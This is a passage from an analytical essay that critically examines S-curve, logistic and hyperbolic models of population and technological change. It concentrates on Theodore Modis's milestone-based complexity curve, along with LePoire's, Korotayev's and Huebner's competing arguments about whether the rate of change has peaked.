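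Calculated from the published parameters of the two English curves, England's proportional growth rate rises from about 0.1 percent a year in the 1660s to 1.4 percent in the late 1840s, and then falls. The second curve was a little slower than the first, taking 166 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, compared with 132. It still produced nearly two centuries of super-exponential growth because its ceiling was so much higher.

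A single logistic curve fitted to data from medieval England would have put the ceiling about ten times too low. The two-curve fit could not have been used to predict the second curve before it began. Marchetti and colleagues accept that their method doesn't predict what comes next, and they declined to say whether humanity faced runaway growth or a slow decline.

The UN now expects world population growth to end this century. The UN (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projected a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a fall to 10.2 billion in 2100. Its estimate for 2100 was 700 million lower than a decade earlier. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the UN still listed as its flagship report in September 2026, gives an 80 percent probability that the peak will come before 2100, up from around 30 percent ten years before. Wood Mackenzie reports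 that in the UN's low-fertility scenario, population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

With hindsight, a hyper-logistic curve describes the slowdown fairly well. Proportional growth peaked in the late 1960s, at about 3.6 billion people, and absolute growth peaked around 1989, at about 5.2 billion. If p and q are equal, absolute growth peaks at half the ceiling, which puts the ceiling at about 10.4 billion. The ratio between the two populations then implies a p of about 2.1, close to the square law that fitted the earlier data. But this estimate assumes that p and q are equal, and it relies on a peak in absolute growth that came nearly thirty years after *Doomsday* was published.

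The hyper-logistic equation also has population levelling off at its ceiling, whereas the UN expects a decline. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, whereas the equation's braking term, 1 − y/L, suggests that they were running out of some resource. Fertility is low in many of the richest countries. When Marchetti and his co-authors wrote, European women were having about 1.4 children each, well below the 2.1 needed to keep numbers steady, though food was hardly scarce there. A population can therefore follow an S-curve for reasons other than the crowding that the equation describes.

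### Does the envelope level off?

Technology has no measure like the birth rate that would show directly whether its growth is ending. Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep replacing exhausted ones, so that the envelope keeps accelerating. English history gives this view some support, since industrial technology lifted a medieval ceiling on population.

David LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, agrees that S-curves follow one another at a quickening pace, but expects the envelope to saturate as well. For the envelope he proposes

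y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

where y is the fraction of the ceiling reached. This is the hyper-logistic equation with p = q = 2. Growth is super-exponential until y reaches one third, and absolute growth peaks at one half. His envelope can thus accelerate just as Kurzweil expects for most of its history and still level off.

LePoire nests smaller transitions within a large logistic curve. He divides the past into biological evolution, human evolution and civilisation, which began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5 thousand years ago. Each phase has about six steps, and each step is about a third as long as the one before. The exact ratio is the square root of 10, so six steps shorten the time scale by a factor of 1,000. After the inflection point, he expects the pattern to run in reverse, with each step longer than the last. If the inflection was in 2000, the twenty-first century would see changes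 about as rapid as those of the twentieth.

The evidence for this is thin. LePoire gives all his dates as 5 or 15 times a power of ten, so much of the regularity comes from rounding. He also counts them in years before the present, and any dates that shrink by a constant ratio on that scale will converge on the present, no matter when someone lists them.

His other example is fundamental physics, whose subfields he treats as S-curves inside a larger one. He places the midpoint of the larger curve in the 1920s, the decade of quantum mechanics, and expects string theory to be half complete in 2030 and 80 percent complete in 2090. Because he assumes the larger curve is symmetrical, he infers one more subfield, which would go from 20 to 80 percent complete between 2100 and 2260. He has no other basis for predicting this subfield, and nobody knows how much physics remains to be discovered. He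 says it's unclear whether the logistic pattern will continue.

Past acceleration can't settle the disagreement, because both views predict it. A slowdown in one technology can't settle it either. In the two-curve example, growth fell from 2.5 percent to 0.4 percent over sixty years, then rose to about 8 percent. An observer in year 60 would have had good reason to conclude that growth was ending.

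The timing of successive S-curves would be more informative. If Kurzweil is right, new technologies should keep arriving at shorter intervals, or at least keep growing faster than the ones they replace. On LePoire's view, the intervals should lengthen and the later curves should be slower once the envelope has passed its midpoint. The envelope's proportional growth rate should also peak well before the midpoint and stay lower through several replacements.

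Ord's work on feedback in AI development suggests also measuring generation time, the time needed to go once around a feedback loop, from one improvement to the next. He argues that super-exponential growth will probably end when this time can't be shortened any further. If the interval between generations of a technology stopped shrinking while the gain from each generation stayed the same, the envelope would become an ordinary exponential. That would count against endless acceleration, but it wouldn't show that a ceiling was near, because the envelope can saturate only if the gains shrink or the intervals lengthen.

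American patents may be an example of acceleration ending in this way. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of patents grew faster than exponentially until about 1860 and exponentially afterwards. Patents are a poor measure of technological progress, since changes in law and business practice affect how many people apply. Still, the series shows that acceleration can give way to steady exponential growth, a third possibility besides Kurzweil's acceleration and LePoire's saturation.

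All these tests require agreement on what counts as a separate S-curve, and the data often don't determine this. Marchetti and his co-authors fitted the population of the United States with four overlapping logistic curves, then drew a larger logistic curve through them that levelled off at around 390 million in about 2100. They admit that other combinations fitted equally well and call the exercise "acrobatic". A fair test would choose the quantity to measure and the rules for counting curves in advance, then wait for the next few curves.

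## How Modis turns historical milestones into a curve that peaks

Modis measures only the time between major turning points in history, so he does not need to count S-curves. The sooner the next turning point arrives, the more change he credits to the last one. In 2002 he applied this rule to the whole history of the universe and concluded that the rate of change had just peaked. In the 2020s he did the same for human history alone, with AI as the latest turning point.

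### Thirteen lists merged into 28 milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fitted them well, but critics objected that his choice of milestones could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists. He ended up with thirteen lists, the last of which was his own, with 25 events. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, supplied 47 events. Other lists came from the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a symposium on the history of life, and Paul Boyer, a biochemist and Nobel laureate.

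Together, the lists had 302 dates. Modis sorted these into time buckets that widen geometrically toward the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) gives dates for all 28 milestones. The table shows the first, every third one after that, and the last few.

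| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion |
| 3 | Solar system, first life | 4 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 6 | Cambrian explosion, land plants | 430 million | 220 million |
| 9 | First primates, asteroid collision | 55 million | 26.5 million |
| 12 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million |
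| 15 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 |
| 18 | Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 |
| 21 | Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| 24 | Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 |
| 25 | Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown |

The buckets account for part of this pattern. If they widen geometrically and each yields one milestone, the gaps will shrink by a roughly constant factor toward the present, almost regardless of the events. Modis says his choice of buckets was not arbitrary, because the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates using several bucket sizes. Even so, the steady shrinking is weaker evidence for a law of history than it looks.

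Of the thirteen lists, only Modis's own has events at the two most recent dates, 50 and 5 years before 2000. Those dates determine the last two gaps, which matter most for finding a peak. He added his list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

### Complexity as the inverse of waiting time

Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important. If I is that shared importance, ΔT the time to the next milestone and ΔC the complexity added, then

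ΔC = I/ΔT

The units are arbitrary, so I can be set to 1. The DNA and transistor milestone came 45 years before the next one, so it scores 1/45, or 0.022. The printing press came 316 years before the next milestone, so it scores 0.0032.

The formula uses only dates, so saying that complexity is at its peak means that the gaps between milestones are at their shortest. Each milestone's score depends on the time until the next one, so 28 milestones give only 27 scores. The Internet's score can't be calculated until the next milestone arrives, and a long wait would lower it, regardless of what the Internet had done in the meantime.

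Modis plots these scores against the milestone's number instead of the calendar year. He explains that no logistic or exponential function of calendar time can describe a quantity that stays near zero for billions of years and then shoots up. On his clock, the 5.5 billion years between the big bang and the Milky Way count as one tick, and so do the 45 years between the transistor and the Internet. If n is the milestone number, the curve he fits is the bell curve of change from a logistic curve:

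ΔC = kL / [(1 + e^(−k(n − n₀))) (1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))]

Here k is the growth rate per milestone, L is the ceiling on accumulated complexity and n₀ is the milestone number at the peak. (Modis writes α for k and M for L.) To turn a forecast back into a date, he divides I by the predicted ΔC, which gives the gap in years.

Modis's bell curve is symmetrical when plotted against milestone number, so the gaps between past milestones recur in roughly reverse order after the peak. His 2002 fit gives gaps of 38, 45, 69, 124, 245 and 508 years after the Internet. The decline is therefore very slow in calendar time, although it spans only a few milestones.

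### The 2002 fit and its exponential rival

The 2002 fit has k = 0.7735 and peaks at milestone 27.89. Milestone 27 is in 1950 and milestone 28 in 1995, so the peak falls in about 1990. By Modis's later figure, accumulated complexity was then at 50.1 percent of its ceiling.

He also fitted an exponential, in which ΔC is multiplied by 2.13 at every milestone, so each gap is 47 percent as long as the one before. After the Internet the gaps are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but they add up to a finite time:

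13.4 × (1 + 0.47 + 0.47² + …) = 13.4/(1 − 0.47) ≈ 25 years

This is why an exponential implies a singularity on Modis's clock but not in calendar time. Modis counted the 25 years from 2000 and remarked that people born in the mid-1940s would live to see "all the change that can ever take place". In his later paper he counted from 1995, so the series ends around 2020.

He treats this absurd result as a common-sense argument for the logistic curve. It's a good argument against gaps that shrink forever, but the gaps could also stop shrinking and settle at a few decades each, which would be neither a singularity nor a decline.

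The statistical comparison favours the logistic curve, though not decisively. Modis fitted both curves to the logarithms of the scores and reports confidence levels of 70 percent for the logistic and 30 percent for the exponential. Each level is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one observed, if both the curve and the error estimates are right. Neither is low enough to reject its curve. The misfit, measured by chi-squared, falls from 28.3 for the exponential to 20.2 for the logistic, which has one extra parameter. That drop would be good evidence of a bend if the error estimates were reliable. But Modis gave clusters containing a single date the average error of the others, and those clusters include the latest ones, where the two curves diverge. He acknowledges that the figures leave out several sources of error, including the assumption of equal importance.

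A reviewer pointed him to a different list, 13 "critical transitions" compiled by Richard Coren. The same procedure gave an even closer fit, with a correlation of 0.9996, but put the peak around 1860. Modis calls this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how few events Coren used, but adds that it must be partly luck. The parameters he prints for Coren's list imply that the next milestone would come in the 2220s, about 280 years after the last entry, digital computing, which Coren dates to 1945.

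### Fourteen milestones of human history

The milestones in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) run from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. Modis kept three of the old lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, and the one he now credits jointly to himself and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists looked at the list and suggested one or two additions each, which he counts as tacit approval. Their responses give some reassurance that no obvious milestone is missing, but they are much weaker evidence than four independent lists would be.

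The result was 128 dates. Modis calls 56 of them major because they concern events mentioned at least twice. Clustering all 128 dates puts the next milestone in 2052, and using only the major ones puts it in 2050. Modis explains that the two estimates agree because the major events dominate the clusters. Both versions also use the same dates for the Internet and AI.

In 2026 Modis published the major dates again, with the same fit: k = 0.8119, L = 0.1849 and n₀ = 13.71. For AI, n is 14, so n − n₀ is 0.29 and

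ΔC = (0.8119 × 0.1849)/(1.790 × 2.265) = 0.0370

The gap is 1/0.0370, or 27 years, which leads to 2050.

The table compares the actual gaps with those from Modis's logistic fit and from an exponential alternative, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the gaps. Only the dates and the parameters of the logistic fit come from Modis. The gaps, the straight line and the other recalculations below are new calculations, using ordinary least squares.

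| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Actual gap | Modis's logistic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 202,000 | 278,000 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 90,000 | 121,000 |
| 3 | Earliest burials | 100,000 | 60,000 | 39,800 | 52,600 |
| 4 | Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 17,700 | 22,800 |
| 5 | First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 4,620 | 7,860 | 9,930 |
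| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 3,500 | 4,310 |
| 7 | Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,536 | 1,121 | 1,560 | 1,870 |
| 8 | Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 700 | 814 |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 319 | 354 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 149 | 154 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity | 97 | 46 | 74 | 67 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
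| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 29 | 13 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 | unknown | 27 | 5.5 |

On the straight line, each gap is 43 percent as long as the one before. The next milestone would come 5.5 years after the AI milestone, in 2028, and all later ones would follow before the end of 2032.

The evidence for a bend is in rows 12 and 13, where the actual gaps of 46 and 28 years are much longer than the 29 and 13 years on the straight line. The logistic curve comes close to both actual gaps. But apart from one tie, each gap in the table is shorter than the one before it, so the falling half of the bell comes entirely from the symmetry of the formula.

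### How much rests on the last few gaps

The forecast also depends on whether Modis fits the curve to the complexity scores or to the logarithms of the gaps. He used the logarithms in 2002 and the scores in the newer papers. A fit to the scores depends mostly on the largest ones, which belong to the latest milestones, while a fit to the logarithms gives every gap the same weight.

Changing the date of the AI milestone shows how sensitive each version is. A reasonable alternative to 2023 is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI research. Using 2012 shortens the last known gap from 28 years to 17 and doesn't change the other twelve.

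| Curve | Fitted to | Next gap if AI is dated 2023 | Next gap if AI is dated 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | complexity scores | 28 years | 9 years (no peak) |
| Exponential | complexity scores | 17 years | 9 years |
| Logistic | logarithms of gaps | 47 years | 23 years |
| Exponential | logarithms of gaps | 5.5 years | 4.7 years |

If the AI milestone is dated to 2023, the four fits put the next milestone between 2028 and 2070. The first row differs slightly from Modis's 27 years because it is a new fit with equal weights. The two exponentials differ by a factor of three, so the choice of scale matters about as much as the choice of curve.

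Moving the date of one milestone, AI, by 11 years to 2012 removes the peak from the kind of fit Modis now uses. The best logistic fit to the scores then has its centre so far in the future that it coincides with the exponential. A fit on the logarithmic scale still peaks, at about milestone 13.2.

Modis's logistic curve fits his own dates better than an exponential does. With AI dated to 2023, the exponential typically misses a gap between milestones by a factor of about 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, and the logistic by about 1.4. With AI dated to 2012, the factors are roughly 1.5 and 1.4. The shrinking of the gaps does slow, but the slowdown is mild, and its size depends on when one thinks AI arrived.

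Modis dates a milestone by when society began to feel its impact. This rule favours 2023 over 2012, when few people outside the field had noticed anything. The rule is reasonable, but he doesn't seem to apply it throughout. He dates the milestone that includes the structure of DNA to 1949, though the structure was discovered in 1953 and its main effects on medicine and industry came decades later.

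His own results have also shifted. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) placed AI at the start of the downward slope and expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but two years later he expected it to add slightly more.

### What an R² of 0.98 measures

Modis supports the 14-milestone fit by plotting fitted scores against actual ones, which gives an R² of 0.980. R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for. It is calculated from squared differences, so large scores dominate it. The scores run from 0.0000025 for fire to 0.036 for the Internet, and the first nine together make up only 6 percent of the total.

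A fit can therefore be badly wrong about the first nine milestones without lowering R² noticeably. Modis's curve gives about half the actual gap for each of the first two, an error of some 200,000 years for fire alone. A more extreme test is to replace the fitted scores of the first nine milestones with zero, which amounts to claiming that those gaps were infinite. R² then falls from 0.955 to 0.953. (The printed dates and parameters give 0.955 instead of the published 0.980, for reasons that aren't clear from Modis's description.)

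So the figure effectively describes four points, the scores from the industrial revolution to the Internet. A bell curve with three adjustable parameters will usually pass close to four rising points. The straight line, which leads to a singularity, has an R² of 0.979 when calculated on the logarithms, where all thirteen gaps count equally.

### Objections and Modis's replies

People who remember recent events better than distant ones will list more milestones closer to the present, even if history never sped up. Modis raised this possibility himself in 2012, after a woman told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember either of them in a thousand years. He accepted that fading memory alone could explain the exponential crowding of milestones.

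In 2025 Modis answered that the greatest milestones are likely to survive in memory. He added that his forecast depends mainly on the six latest milestones, which date from the Renaissance onward, and that this period is too short for anything so important to have been forgotten. He also thinks a recent milestone is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once, and of nuclear energy in advance.

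This is a fair reply to the worry about forgetting, but it means that 700,000 years of dates contribute almost nothing to the position of the peak. It also doesn't settle how to divide up recent events. Modis counts social media and big data as part of the AI milestone. Giving them their own milestone in 2007 would split the 28-year gap into gaps of 12 and 16 years.

The assumption that all milestones are equally important is harder to defend. Modis argued in 2002 that keeping only the most important milestones makes their average importance high and the spread around it small. In 2026 he called the assumption a simplification but said that the milestones are "broadly comparable in civilizational weight". That may be true to within a factor of two or three, which isn't close enough for this purpose. If the Internet were twice as important as the other milestones, its score would double, as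 it would if AI had arrived in 2009.

Modis defines importance partly by the time until the next milestone. Nobody can know that time for AI until the next milestone arrives, so by his own definition it's too early to say whether AI belongs on the list.

Others object to putting the big bang in the same series as the Internet. Modis replies that dropping the first two cosmic milestones changes the curves imperceptibly. He says the scores follow a pure exponential until well into human history, so one could leave out everything before humans and still get much the same fit. The 14-milestone version confirms this. He also argues that only the human point of view counts, citing the physicist John Wheeler's idea that the laws of physics depend on consciousness, but he doesn't need this argument if the early milestones make no difference. However, those milestones can't support his claim of a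 peak either, since they fit a curve without one just as well.

Modis's own close-up of the 2002 data raises a further difficulty. He drew seven smaller S-curves through the scores by eye, because there were too few points to fit them. On his reading, the gaps between milestones stayed roughly constant for long periods, including almost 800 million years after multicellular life appeared, and then began to shrink again. He also places the twentieth century on such a plateau, at the end of a growth phase centred on the steam engine. He expects the next step to be downward, although all the earlier steps went up.

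### The same dates as a hyperbola

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil graphed Modis's milestones, leaving out the big bang and starting with the Milky Way. He plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and got a nearly straight descending line, which he read as exponential acceleration.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, argues that Kurzweil misread his own graph. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, took one divided by each gap as the rate of milestones per year and looked for the curve that best fitted it in calendar time. He found a hyperbola:

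rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. R² is 0.999, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil describes a hyperbola of this kind a few pages after the milestone graphs without connecting the two.

The exponential that Modis rejected is nearly the same claim as the hyperbola, but it is a function of milestone number instead of calendar time. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the time left until the gaps run out is the current gap divided by 1 − r. The rate of milestones is then 1/(1 − r) divided by the time left, which is a hyperbola in calendar time. Modis's r of 0.47 gives a numerator of 1.89, not far from Korotayev's 2.054. In both versions, each gap takes up about half of the time remaining.

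Korotayev then tried a list by Alexander Panov, a Moscow physicist who had worked independently of Modis and used entirely different sources. The best-fitting curve was almost identical, with a singularity in 2027. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) recalls that he had strong doubts about how both men chose and dated their milestones, and took their work seriously only after seeing how well one simple equation described both lists.

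The agreement is less surprising than it looks. A gap can never be longer than the time left until the singularity, so the two quantities shrink together as the list approaches the present. Even if every gap were a random share of the time left, anywhere from a fifth to four fifths, a log-log plot covering billions of years would have an R² of about 0.995. The dates match because both lists have a milestone in 1950 and the next one in the 1990s, 1995 for Modis and 1991 for Panov. If that gap takes up about half of the time left in 1950, the singularity falls in the 2030s or around 2040, and the earlier points shift it by only a few years. Korotayev himself puts much of the closeness of the dates down to coincidence.

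He doesn't expect a singularity in 2029 either. He reads the date as a sign that the old pattern must end around then, and thinks the slowdown began decades earlier, as it did with world population. So he agrees with Modis about what comes next, but his fitted curve has no inflection point. He infers one from the comparison with population and from other evidence of slowing growth.

Korotayev's equation gives a gap of about 17 years after the Internet, which would put the next milestone around 2012. Modis's 2002 logistic curve gives a gap of 38 years, which would put it in 2033. The date he chose for AI, 2023, is almost exactly halfway between those two dates.

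## Reasons given for a peak in the rate of change

The falling half of Modis's curve comes from the formula he fitted, so he needs some other reason to expect change to slow. He has given three, drawn from physics, population growth and the way societies react to runaway trends. Other writers point to limits on energy, learning and attention, or try to measure a slowdown directly by counting innovations, patents and papers.

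### Complexity as the growth of entropy

Entropy is, loosely, a measure of disorder, and it never falls in a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Complexity, or how hard a system is to describe, seems to rise and then fall. A cup of coffee with cream floating on top is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls that form in between are hard to describe.

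Modis turned this observation into an equation in 2022. He defined entropy S as a system's information content and complexity C as its capacity to take in information at a given time, and concluded that

C = dS/dt

so complexity is the rate at which entropy grows. He argued that the entropy of the universe accelerated at first and must level off in the end, when matter and energy have spread out evenly. That gives some kind of S-curve, and the rate of growth along an S-curve is a bell.

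Modis acknowledges that the equation follows directly from his definitions. It therefore can't confirm them, and it doesn't show when entropy grows fastest. He takes that date from his milestones, so the entropy argument depends on the fit it is meant to explain. His symmetrical curve gave the universe another 15 billion years, far less than physics allows. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette put the final state about 10¹⁰⁰ years away in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), the coffee study that Modis cites in support.

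The definition also changes what his scores mean. His formula gives the complexity that each milestone adds, so shrinking scores should mean that complexity is still growing, but more slowly. Modis now treats the same scores as complexity itself, and their running total as something close to entropy, so shrinking scores mean that complexity is falling. The dates fit both readings equally well, but only the second supports his forecast of a less complex world.

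In 2026 Modis illustrated the equation with a die that wears down over centuries of throws. At first the rounded corners allow a seventh outcome, which makes the die harder to predict. Eventually it becomes a sphere, which always lands the same way. A throw of a fair die carries log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information. A seventh outcome can raise this to 2.81 bits at most, and a throw of the sphere carries none. The die therefore starts at 92 percent of its maximum complexity and ends at zero, so the curve is not a symmetrical bell. Modis says the sphere has maximum entropy, which makes sense only if entropy means the total information from all throws so far.

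### The coffee simulation and its correction

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette simulated a cup of coffee and cream as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped a cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. To measure complexity, they averaged the grid over small squares, rounded each average to coffee, cream or mixed, and compressed the result with a file-compression program. Intricate patterns produce larger files than plain ones. They used the compressed size of the original grid as their measure of entropy.

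In the main simulation of cream mixing into coffee, complexity rose and then fell while entropy climbed toward a maximum. In a control simulation, the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. The researchers proved that complexity stays low in this case, but their measurements still showed a peak, which they traced to rounding errors along the border between cream and coffee. A finer scale and a correction for stray cells flattened the control's peak but not the main simulation's.

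A few days after the paper appeared, Brent Werness of the University of Washington found a serious error in it. In a June 2014 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that a 2009 theorem rules out high complexity in the main simulation as well. The simulation's peak was probably a leftover rounding error. He stood by the general idea and the way of measuring it, but called the simulation a bad example. Eight years later, Modis still cited the paper as a quantitative demonstration that complexity declines symmetrically. In 2026 he described it as an attempt that remained unpublished.

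The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, is a better example of complexity peaking between order and disorder. Carroll agreed in the discussion below the post that it was a very good one. Its atoms all line up at low temperatures and point in random directions at high temperatures, but at a critical temperature in between they form patches of every size. However, this peak occurs as temperature rises, not as time passes.

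A peak also doesn't have to be symmetrical in time. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015), which applies a different measure to a simulated expanding gas, also predicts a maximum at intermediate times. It plots time on a logarithmic scale because the gas takes more and more steps to change noticeably as it spreads. A bell curve that looked symmetrical on that scale would, in ordinary time, fall much more slowly than it rose.

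Even a sound coffee experiment would have supported a different definition of complexity from Modis's, because it measured how intricate a picture was at one moment. Aaronson explained to a commenter that this intricacy need not track the rate at which a system uses up its free energy, the energy available to do work. In the control simulation, that rate should rise, peak and fall, although no interesting structure ever forms. Using up free energy produces entropy, so dS/dt can follow a bell curve in a system that never becomes complex.

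### An open system

The Earth receives sunlight and gives off the same energy as heat at a much lower temperature, which carries away roughly twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight brought. Living things and societies can therefore keep building up order for as long as the sun shines without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because most of the disorder the law requires ends up in space.

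Modis accepts that his milestones describe an open system. He cites the physicist Walter Grandy, who argued that the rate of change of entropy governs large-scale processes in such systems. That makes the rate important, but doesn't show that it measures complexity or is near a peak. Modis also finds rough support in the age of the sun, which is 4.6 billion years old and has about 5.5 billion left. A peak hundreds of millions of years from now would fit those figures just as well.

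Modis has become more careful about the equation's scope. In 2022 he conceded that entropy and complexity don't always correspond one to one, but thought the equation might hold beyond his own definitions. In 2026 he wrote that it "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases" and claimed only that it offers qualitative insight. In the same paper he suggests that society may be near the "edge of chaos", a state between order and randomness in which many systems are at their most complex. He cites research suggesting that adaptive systems evolve toward this state. If they also stay there, one would expect a plateau instead of a decline.

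### The population peak

For his population argument, Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population since 1950, with a ceiling of around 9 billion. The yearly increase on this curve peaks in 1997. He compared the yearly increase with his complexity curve and found that both were bell-shaped, and that population was 23 to 25 years ahead, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing to society. He says this doesn't prove causation but supports the idea that people drive complexity through their interactions.

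Shifting one of two single-peaked curves along the time axis can always align their peaks. The lag is the distance between the peaks, so a single pair of peaks gives one estimate of the lag and no way to test it. A lag of zero could have been explained by more people having more interactions, and a lag of forty years would have matched the age at which careers peak.

The lag is also uncertain. The yearly increase actually peaked around 1989, eight years earlier than on Modis's curve. His complexity fit peaks at milestone 13.71, in about 2015, though he draws AI, at 2023, as the highest point. The lag is between 18 and 34 years, depending on which of these dates one uses.

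If the lag reflects the time children need to grow up, births are a better measure than the yearly increase in population, which also depends on deaths. Births worldwide peaked around 2012, so the same reasoning would put the peak of complexity in the mid-2030s.

Modis supports his case with the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a declining population means declining innovation, but he rephrases it to refer to a declining rate of population growth. The difference matters because a population that grows more slowly still has more potential inventors every year. By Hanson's argument, innovation would start to fall when population does, which the UN expects in the 2080s. Testing Modis's lag would require comparing many peaks, for example by checking whether regions whose population growth peaked early also saw innovation peak a generation later.

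### Limits on energy, learning and attention

Modis argued in 2012 that societies regulate runaway trends, often without a conscious decision. His examples include deaths in car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation. He also suggested that the environmentalists who fought nuclear power in the 1980s may have been reacting to how fast it was growing. People had obvious reasons to stop most of these trends, so the examples provide little evidence of whether or when societies would restrain technologies that people want.

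LePoire, who expects an envelope of many S-curves to level off, gives more specific reasons, and the first in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* is energy. He estimates that a person living on food energy alone uses about 100 watts, a western European in the late Renaissance used about 500, an American in 1860 used about 3,500, and an American today uses 15,000. Each step multiplied energy use by roughly four to seven. Another fivefold step would take it to 75,000 watts per person, and fossil fuels are finite.

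But technology can advance without using more energy. LePoire says that the United States uses about half the energy it would have needed without the efficiency improvements that began in the 1970s. How much an energy limit matters also depends on the definition of complexity. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, the flow of energy through each gram of a system, and notes that human society and its devices score relatively high (Chaisson 2013). On this measure, a ceiling on energy use would limit complexity fairly directly. However, a machine that did the same work with less energy would count as less complex, so the measure is a poor guide to technological progress.

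LePoire's evidence for a limit on learning is his logistic curve for fundamental physics, which has its midpoint in the 1920s and takes about 210 years to go from 20 to 80 percent. He chose physics because its discoveries have led to so much technology. But the curve would support a peak in the rate of technological change today only if discoveries took about a century to have their full effect, and he doesn't derive such a delay.

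He also sees a limit on how quickly societies can respond. He finds three waves of environmental concern: urban sanitation around 1915, national air and water quality around 1972, and international problems around 1995. The interval between waves shrank from 57 years to 23, while the problems took longer to resolve. This trend can't continue indefinitely, but two intervals are too few to show where it stops.

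One of LePoire's own tests gave evidence against his conclusion that the inflection was close. If innovations were spreading faster than the leading countries could produce new ones, productivity around the world should have been converging, but he found that the leaders' advantage was still growing. His claim is milder than Modis's, since he says only that change will stop accelerating and that half of all discoveries are still to come.

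Modis also cites Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, who studied profound social changes over shorter periods, as corroborating his expectation that complexity will decline, but their agreement doesn't explain why it should. His argument about attention comes closer to an explanation. He says choosing among 20 or 30 options is hard because each needs consideration, whereas someone facing millions will turn to shortcuts such as choosing at random. This would make life simpler for the person choosing but wouldn't reduce the number of options.

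### Huebner's innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, tried to measure the slowdown without choosing his own milestones. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and fitted a bell curve, modified to allow for population growth. The curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people.

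He attributed the decline to an economic limit on technology. For instance, a canal across the United States from the Atlantic to the Pacific is physically possible but would never be worth its cost. He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

Huebner's peak is in innovations per person, and he notes that the total number of innovations was higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. The following figures for the total are a new calculation from his published formula and standard population estimates.

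| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Total events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |

The total peaks around 1980, more than a century after the rate per person, at about twice its 1873 level. This is closer to Modis's date for the peak in change, but Modis and Huebner disagree about how much is still to come. Modis's 2002 curve had reached only half of its ceiling by 1990, while Huebner's leaves 15 percent for the years after 2004.

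The most damaging objection is that the compilers of the event list had to decide how many entries to give each period, and nothing ensures that an entry from 1990 is as important as one from 1850. Huebner points out that the list has 37 entries for space shuttle missions and argues that removing such minor events would make the decline steeper. But compilers may also leave out recent work whose importance isn't yet clear. If they gave every decade the same number of entries, the rate per person would fall automatically as population grew.

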